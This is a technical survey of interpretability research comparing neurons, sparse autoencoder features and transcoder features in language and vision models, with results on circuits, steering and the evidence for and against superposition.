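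One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Few units in image networks are nearly as precise. Its precision rose from 25% when it was barely active to 98% at high activations. It also failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature fired instead.

Bricken and colleagues then set the feature to zero and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This was an independent test, because the autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effects on the output. A second language model, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

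Nobody would have found this feature by studying single neurons. At least 27 neurons contributed noticeably to its direction, and the neuron whose activations matched it best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic appeared in only one neuron's top 20 examples, and in only one of those examples. But Bricken and colleagues chose features that were easy to check for their detailed studies. A script is defined by a list of characters, while most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no such definition.

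Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and errors in code. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some also responded to images, even though the team had trained the autoencoders only on text.

Larger dictionaries also had a higher proportion of "dead" features, which never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the dictionary of one million, 35% in the dictionary of four million and 65% in the dictionary of 34 million. The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features (roughly 12 million against 2.7 million).

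### Are they easier to interpret than neurons?

Most of the evidence favours learned features. For language models, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that learned features do much better than neurons on automated scores, even when only the most active neurons in a layer are counted, which gives neurons an advantage.

For image models, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared learned features and neurons directly. The researchers mixed pictures for features and neurons, 640 per layer, and rated each as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated the features as more interpretable in every layer.

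Prediction is a stricter test than ratings. In Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's automated version of the prediction task, learned features scored no better overall than a layer's own units. The two results came from different networks and autoencoders, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the advantage of learned features in image models looks less secure than it does from the ratings alone.

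The 2025 study of vision transformers also included a test that doesn't rely on human judgment. For each photograph, the test selected the most important neurons or features in every layer as a circuit, replaced everything outside the circuit with typical values, and measured how much of the network's output for the class remained. The table gives the average over circuits of different sizes.

| Model | Circuits of neurons | Circuits of learned features |
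|---|---|---|
| supervised vision transformer | 61.4% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 42.8% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 32.4% | 82.3% |

Random circuits scored between 25% and 30%. Part of the advantage is automatic, because most learned features are inactive on any one photograph, and leaving out an inactive feature changes little. That inactivity is also what makes such features useful, because an explanation of one decision can be short if most of the parts had nothing to do with it.

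### Imitating the computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity in a layer but not how the layer produced it. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that this makes circuits hard to trace, because a feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each of which applies its own non-linear function. Following a feature through a layer therefore means following all of those neurons.

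A transcoder replaces the layer instead. It has the same encoder and decoder, but it receives the layer's input and learns to produce the layer's output. Paulo and colleagues added a shortcut that handles whatever part of the computation is a plain weighted sum:

ŷ = W₂·TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip·x + b₂

Here x is the layer's input, ŷ is the imitation of its output, and TopK keeps only the k largest feature activations. They scored the features by detection, in which a language model judges which passages should activate a feature and guessing would score 50%. They also put each replacement into the original model and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose.

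| Model | Detection score: autoencoder | Detection score: transcoder with shortcut | Rise in loss: autoencoder | Rise in loss: transcoder with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The transcoders did better on both counts in every model. Their descriptions also stayed accurate at weaker activations, where labels usually go wrong.

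None of these scores can show that the features are the parts the network really uses, because nobody knows the true parts in an ordinary model. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by using their sparse language model, in which only eight neurons per layer are active at a time. Its neurons are known and mostly readable, so learned features can be checked against them. The researchers trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, each with as many features as the layer has neurons, and measured how closely each neuron's output direction matched the nearest learned one, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.71 and the autoencoder 0.47.

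The autoencoder did poorly even though the conditions favoured it. Every output of this layer is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, as a sparse autoencoder assumes, and the autoencoder's dictionary could have reproduced that list exactly. The transcoder had a different advantage because its design closely resembles the layer it was imitating. It kept its lead when the researchers changed how many features it could use and how it selected them, but an ordinary layer may resemble a transcoder much less.

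The same model also supports the idea behind learned features. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer's 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer became a mixture, corresponding mainly to about 150 of the original neurons. One combined a pattern that leads to words for body parts with another that leads to expressions of time. Anyone labelling those 1,024 neurons one by one would miss the parts that the layer was trained to imitate.

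### Good scores from untrained networks

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They applied the automated scores to a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then judged whether the right tokens were highlighted in new text.

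In many of these comparisons, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models' features. The gap was wider in small models, which fits with Bricken and colleagues' finding that the scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a further control, the researchers replaced each word with fresh noise every time it appeared, and the resulting features scored near chance.

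A random network still receives a consistent signal for each word, so an autoencoder can find features that fire on one particular word and are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract, but in random models the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

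So a high score shows that a feature is easy to describe, not that the network learned it. This doesn't make the features of trained models worthless, but researchers need other evidence, such as how removing the Arabic feature changes the model's predictions. A random network couldn't pass that test, because it has no sensible predictions to damage.

### Features that depend on the settings

Researchers have to choose how many features may be active at once, and the choice affects what the features mean. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* (2026), using artificial data whose true features they knew.

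Suppose fur and claws are two perpendicular features that often occur together, and an image with both gives the activations (1, 1). If the autoencoder may use only one feature per image, a correct dictionary, with separate directions for fur and claws, can reconstruct only one of them. A dictionary with a single "fur and claws" direction reconstructs the image exactly, so training will produce that mixed direction instead.

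In their larger experiment, there were 50 features, with an average of 11 active at once. An autoencoder allowed 11 active features recovered all 50. When limited to five, an autoencoder learned mixtures of the true features, with a reconstruction error of 2.73. A correct dictionary that the researchers built by hand had a higher error, 4.88, under the same limit. Anyone who compared the two by reconstruction error, as is usual, would have chosen the wrong one. An autoencoder can also mix features that rarely occur together. In the researchers' example, a feature for French poetry may include a small negative amount of Harry Potter.

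Allowing too many features also produced mixtures, but many features were still correct, whereas allowing too few corrupted every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few. They suggest choosing the number that makes the learned directions as close to perpendicular as possible. This method recovered the true number in the artificial data, and in Gemma-2-2B its choice matched the setting whose features worked best for simple classification tasks.

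The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. The Arabic feature has a close match in a second model, which shows that some features are stable, but that example was hand-picked. The survey also lists absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because a separate lion feature covers that case. The general feature then has exceptions that are missing from its label. Transcoders are just as prone to this.

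Every dictionary of features also leaves out some of the network's activity. Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, so they may have missed up to 35%. The missing part has no labels, and there is no reason to assume it is unimportant.

When researchers can already name a concept, the natural alternative to an autoencoder feature is a direction fitted to labelled examples, as in *Net2Vec*. That direction has an advantage because it is trained only to pick out the concept, not to reconstruct the rest of the layer. The case for an autoencoder is strongest when researchers don't know which concepts to look for.

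### Reading a feature is still reading a unit

Researchers label learned features mostly with the methods they used for neurons. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts that activate each feature most strongly. The study of vision transformers shows the images, patches and classes that activate a feature most. Kim and colleagues checked their concept vectors by synthesising images that strongly activated those vectors.

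The objections to neurons therefore also apply to learned features. An encoder's output, like a neuron's, is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, and Geirhos and colleagues' theorems about extreme inputs also cover it. The illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT also appeared for combinations of neurons. The Arabic feature's 25% precision at its weakest activations is a mild example of what top exemplars leave out. Sampling from the whole range of activations, as Paulo and colleagues did, is as necessary for features as for neurons.

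### Training a network to be readable

Another option is to train the network so that its own neurons are interpretable, which avoids relying on a second model that might misrepresent it. Bricken and colleagues tried this before turning to autoencoders. They forced activations to be sparse, and in some models they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time. Superposition is impossible in those models, but their neurons still responded to unrelated things.

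Bricken and colleagues explain this with a network that has a single on-or-off neuron. Four features, A to D, are equally common, never occur together, and each determines the next word. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly after A but must otherwise guess among three words, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, which gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. They concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic.

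The sparse model of October 2026 suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least for simple text. Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 of its neurons at random and found a recognisable concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The argument about the single neuron still holds, but it loses force when a layer has thousands of neurons to share out the features. Across 35 models, they found that the loss followed

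loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the layers, as a multiple of the model's basic size, and K is the number of neurons active at once. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 costs no accuracy if the layers become about 2.3 times as wide. Nobody knows whether the exchange rate stays so cheap for larger models and harder material.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the connections sparse instead. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could affect very few others. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. These circuits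 were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training text.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has two neurons in an early layer. One fires on any opening quotation mark, and the other has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention step, which copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

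Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and tests whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted particular failures from this method. Two brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in a hundred give only 0.02, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as flat. The model did close such lists with too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in a comment made it use too many. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. Leavitt and Morcos had asked for this kind of prediction.

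The researchers had picked three circuits because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions, though less than in ordinary models. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the surviving ones could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models.

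Sparse weights are much less efficient than sparse activations. Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and they had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the best.

They hope instead to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges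 are a kind of sparse autoencoder, so an explanation that relies on them again depends on a second model being accurate.

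## Are the neurons of language models usable after all?

Since 2025, several groups have reported that the neurons of ordinary language models are often good enough to work with. If so, researchers wouldn't need a second model or a specially trained network. But the evidence supports some uses of neurons much better than others.

These neurons are in a transformer's feed-forward (MLP) layers. Such a layer already works much like a transcoder. It calculates an activation for each neuron, multiplies that activation by a fixed list of numbers (the neuron's output direction), and adds up the results. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model that several of these studies use, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers.

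*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tests neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests that other researchers designed for autoencoders. Neurons and autoencoder features scored in a similar range on all eight measures. In one test, a simple classifier uses feature activations to recognise properties of a text, such as its sentiment. On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right 87.9% of the time with autoencoder features and 87.6% with neurons.

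This tie is weak evidence for neurons, because the classifier also reached 83.7% with neurons from a model with random weights. Since the test barely separates a trained network from an untrained one, we can't use it to learn much about which parts of the trained network are better.

Ye and colleagues also found that most transcoder features had no similar neuron in the layer the transcoder imitates, and suggested that transcoders may produce features that the model doesn't have. The mismatch alone doesn't show this, because if neurons are mixtures of features, even a perfect transcoder would learn directions that match no neuron.

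### Finding the neurons behind one behaviour

A more demanding test is to see how few neurons can carry out a task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Each example is paired with one that needs the other verb form, such as "The parent". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it.

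They measured performance, m, as the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they fixed everything outside it at its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the performance of the whole model, and m(∅) is the performance with every unit under study fixed at its average. They then did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else (C̄) to work normally:

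completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Suppose the whole model scores 5 and the fully fixed model scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6 and the rest of the model alone scores 1.4, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. The completeness test shows whether the rest of the model contains backup copies of the circuit.

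### Looking in the right place

Earlier circuit studies had compared learned features with the outputs of a feed-forward layer. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, which the layer then multiplies by their output directions and adds together to produce its output (a step called the output projection or down projection). This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The size of the difference makes sense because the projection in Llama 3.1 8B turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 output numbers, and each neuron contributes to nearly all of them. If agreement depended on a single neuron, a circuit built from activations would need only that neuron. After the projection, the neuron's effect is spread over thousands of numbers and mixed with the effects of every other neuron, so the circuit would need a large share of those numbers. Arora and colleagues suggest that the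 activations work better because they form a privileged basis and the outputs do not. Circuit researchers had therefore been rejecting neurons partly because of measurements taken after the projection had mixed them together.

### RelP

Even so, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. The remaining gap came from the method of choosing neurons.

Ablating every neuron in turn would take far too long, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient. For a neuron v, a sentence x and its partner x′, the estimate is

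score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

If the activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and the gradient is 0.4, the neuron gets a score of 0.8. But a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change, and it may be quite different a short distance away. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each of which needs its own backward pass through the model.

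RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one pass. It takes the gradient of a simplified model in which some quantities are frozen at their values for the given sentence. For example, Llama's non-linear function multiplies its input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z. When z is 2, σ(z) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, so multiplying slope by input gives 2.18, more than the whole output. RelP freezes σ(z) at 0.88, which makes the slope 0.88 and the product 1.76, equal to the output. RelP also freezes the attention weights, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the divisor in the steps that rescale activations.

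Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient. If the signals are 3 and 4, their product is 12, and the ordinary calculation credits each signal with all 12. Halving the gradient credits each with 6. With these rules, the scores in every layer add up to the same total.

Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to rank the neurons, then tested the resulting circuits on the real model. About 200 neurons (counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching circuits of autoencoder features. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported this conclusion. RelP also needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients when the researchers chose circuits without using the partner sentences.

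Two hundred neurons are still a lot to understand, and the connections between them are harder to understand. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to get a faithfulness above 0.8. Agreement is also a narrow task that comes up in almost every sentence, so its circuit may be unusually small.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first infer that the state is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues had used a transcoder that spans several layers to trace this kind of reasoning in another model.

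RelP picked out 257 neurons for the Dallas question. From these, the researchers chose 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

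The six groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found, but the match is limited evidence because hand-picking 23 neurons by their descriptions left out 91% of the circuit. The steering is better evidence, because a group can have a plausible label and still have no effect when steered, as happened with the "state" group.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 questions about state capitals. For most of the questions, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL for which changing one neuron was enough. The result doesn't show what else this neuron does, because all 50 questions follow the same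 pattern.

### Groups that the model uses again and again

Agreement and state capitals are tasks that researchers chose. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons without specifying any task:

1. For each of ten million prompts, score every neuron's influence on the predicted next token, and keep the top five in each layer.
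2. Link two neurons if they appear together in these lists much more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. Use a standard algorithm to divide the linked neurons into tightly connected groups, or "communities".
4. Test the groups on another ten million prompts. Setting a group to zero should change the prediction a lot. Setting all the other neurons in the same layers to zero should change it little, apart from a few "always on" neurons that the test leaves alone.

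The researchers also checked that the layers affected the prediction. If the layers had no effect, a group could pass the last test for that reason alone.

One community has six neurons, spread over six layers, and makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". On average, the model gave its top prediction a probability of 0.57, and removing the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, removing them changed the top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". Keeping just the six and the four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, changed the probability by only 0.08.

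Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, even with the other neurons in those layers already switched off. Ablating neurons individually, as Morcos and colleagues did, would have suggested that none of them mattered. But not every community has this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron ruined the prediction.

The method found thousands of communities, but they explain only a small part of what the model does. For 10.3% of prompts, some community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that accounted for 12 or more layers. Most communities also do simple things. According to an automatic classification, 42.3% complete common phrases, and 3.7% retrieve information or compute something. The search covered only activity at the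 last token of each prompt, so it would have missed communities that work across several positions.

In both studies, researchers chose small sets of neurons by their causal effect on a prediction, and used descriptions only to interpret the neurons they had already chosen. The new evidence supports this use of neurons, but not the practice that Morcos and colleagues warned about, which is picking one neuron because the inputs that activate it most look alike and then assuming that the model depends on it.

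### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, transcoders may be learning many features that match them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for such matches in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

Neurons in these models are slightly more complicated than ReLU neurons. Each one calculates two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a second sum u, and its activation is roughly g × u when the gate is strongly open. The activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two cases often mean different things. Shabalin and Piotrowski treated them as two separate units. A large positive activation needs both sums to be large and positive, so the input direction for the positive unit is the weights for g plus the weights for u. The input direction for the negative unit is the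 weights for u minus the weights for g.

A transcoder feature counted as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same neuron. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost never have a similarity close to 0.6.

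The table gives results at the 0.6 threshold for transcoders two thirds of the way through each model in Gemma 3, a family Google released in 2025.

| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of all feature activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

This helps explain why Ye and colleagues found so few matches. Most features in a dictionary match no neuron, but those that do are active far more often than the rest.

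The shares depend on the threshold and the layer. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, neuron features accounted for 14% to 59% of activity, and for more than half in only seven of the 13 transcoders.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting point. With a dictionary of about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 reappeared in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, about 22,000 reappeared, and 10,500 of those were neuron features. A dictionary 32 times as large had only about twice as many stable features.

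They conclude that most of what transcoders learn reliably is a copy of the neurons, but a result in their own appendix weakens this. They got these numbers with transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features. When they instead gave each feature its own activation threshold, as most of the 13 public transcoders do, about 67,000 features were stable and only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the stable features must then be something else, and the paper doesn't explain what.

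In another test, which doesn't depend on retraining, they calculated how a layer and its transcoder would each respond to a slight change in input, and compared the two responses. In the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the real layer about as well as the whole transcoder did, with a similarity of around 0.3 in the layer they studied most closely. The other features alone reached about 0.05. This is good evidence that neuron features account for most of the transcoder's accuracy for small changes, though 0.3 is not a close match, and larger changes could give a different result.

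### Which makes the better replacement?

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders with neurons as replacements for the model's original layers. For the neuron version, they kept only the most active neurons for each token, typically between 32 and 128 per layer. This worked badly on Gemma 3 4B until they trained a correction for each layer, which replaces each output number with a weighted sum of all the layer's output numbers. With the correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, and the same happened in other models. The transcoders still reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately, so some of what the transcoders capture apparently makes little difference to the predictions.

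The comparison gives neurons an advantage, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve predictions and then scored the result on how well it preserved them. They describe no such training for the transcoders. The Gemma transcoders did better than neurons on a different measure, the share of a prediction that a traced circuit accounts for, when circuits used between 10 and 100 features per token.

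### Where transcoders still do better

The same paper shows that neurons are easiest to read when they are most active. In one test, a language model was given ten passages that activate one neuron and ten that activate another, then had to decide which neuron a further passage belonged to. When the passages came from the top of each neuron's activation range, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When they came from the whole range, neurons scored noticeably lower than transcoder features. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same weakness in image units when they asked people to predict responses to less extreme photographs.

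Neurons are also less useful in early layers. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced circuits with transcoders, neuron features made up at least 40% of the late part of the circuit for all but one transcoder. They never made up more than 33% of the early part, and their share fell as the researchers reduced the circuit to its most influential features.

Neurons in early layers almost never single out a specific pair of words. The researchers took 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", and found the neuron and the transcoder feature in the first six layers that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each neuron or feature contained its pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

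Groups of neurons did much better. A classifier using eight neurons from one layer could distinguish the right pair from near misses almost as well as one using eight transcoder features. So the neurons contain the information, but no single neuron represents the pair. The transcoder's advantage also depends on how it was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for one kind of transcoder, 2.6% for a more ordinary kind, and 0.6% for neurons.

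A transcoder can help even when its features resemble neurons. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer respond, but each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder combines two to four neurons at a time, and some of the resulting features respond only to red.

### Can every neuron have a description?

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that most neurons can be described individually. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each layer into many small networks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them.

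They report that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations for each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons caused them and which used them. Most neurons had a single role or one far more important than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

Another language model could use a neuron's description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom contains near misses. Tigges and colleagues also ran a harder one. They removed a neuron, then replaced its activations with values that a language model had predicted from the description. At high activations, the predicted values repaired 73% of the damage that replacement values could repair. A vague or wrong description would be unlikely to repair that much.

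Their sparsity figure excludes the neurons of the one expert they left untouched, which processes every token, as *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out. Counting those neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. The post also reports measurements on 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read that many labels to explain one word.

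Cammarata makes the strongest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the essay that the Goodfire paper accompanies. He helped establish the idea of polysemantic units but now thinks he and others misread the evidence. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. He attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that gradually extend to related things. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually also responded to "do it yourself". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one thing.

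Part of the disagreement comes from judging neurons by their inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a Llama neuron that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output makes the word "John" more likely, which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

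Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features probably share directions in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not among the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. The argument rests on theory and small artificial networks, and it predicts the pattern that Shone and Dunlap report.

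In their companion article, *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons for practical safety work. They chose neurons from their descriptions, their most activating passages and their effects on the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than a trained classifier. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output directions worked about as well as steering it with directions found by training.
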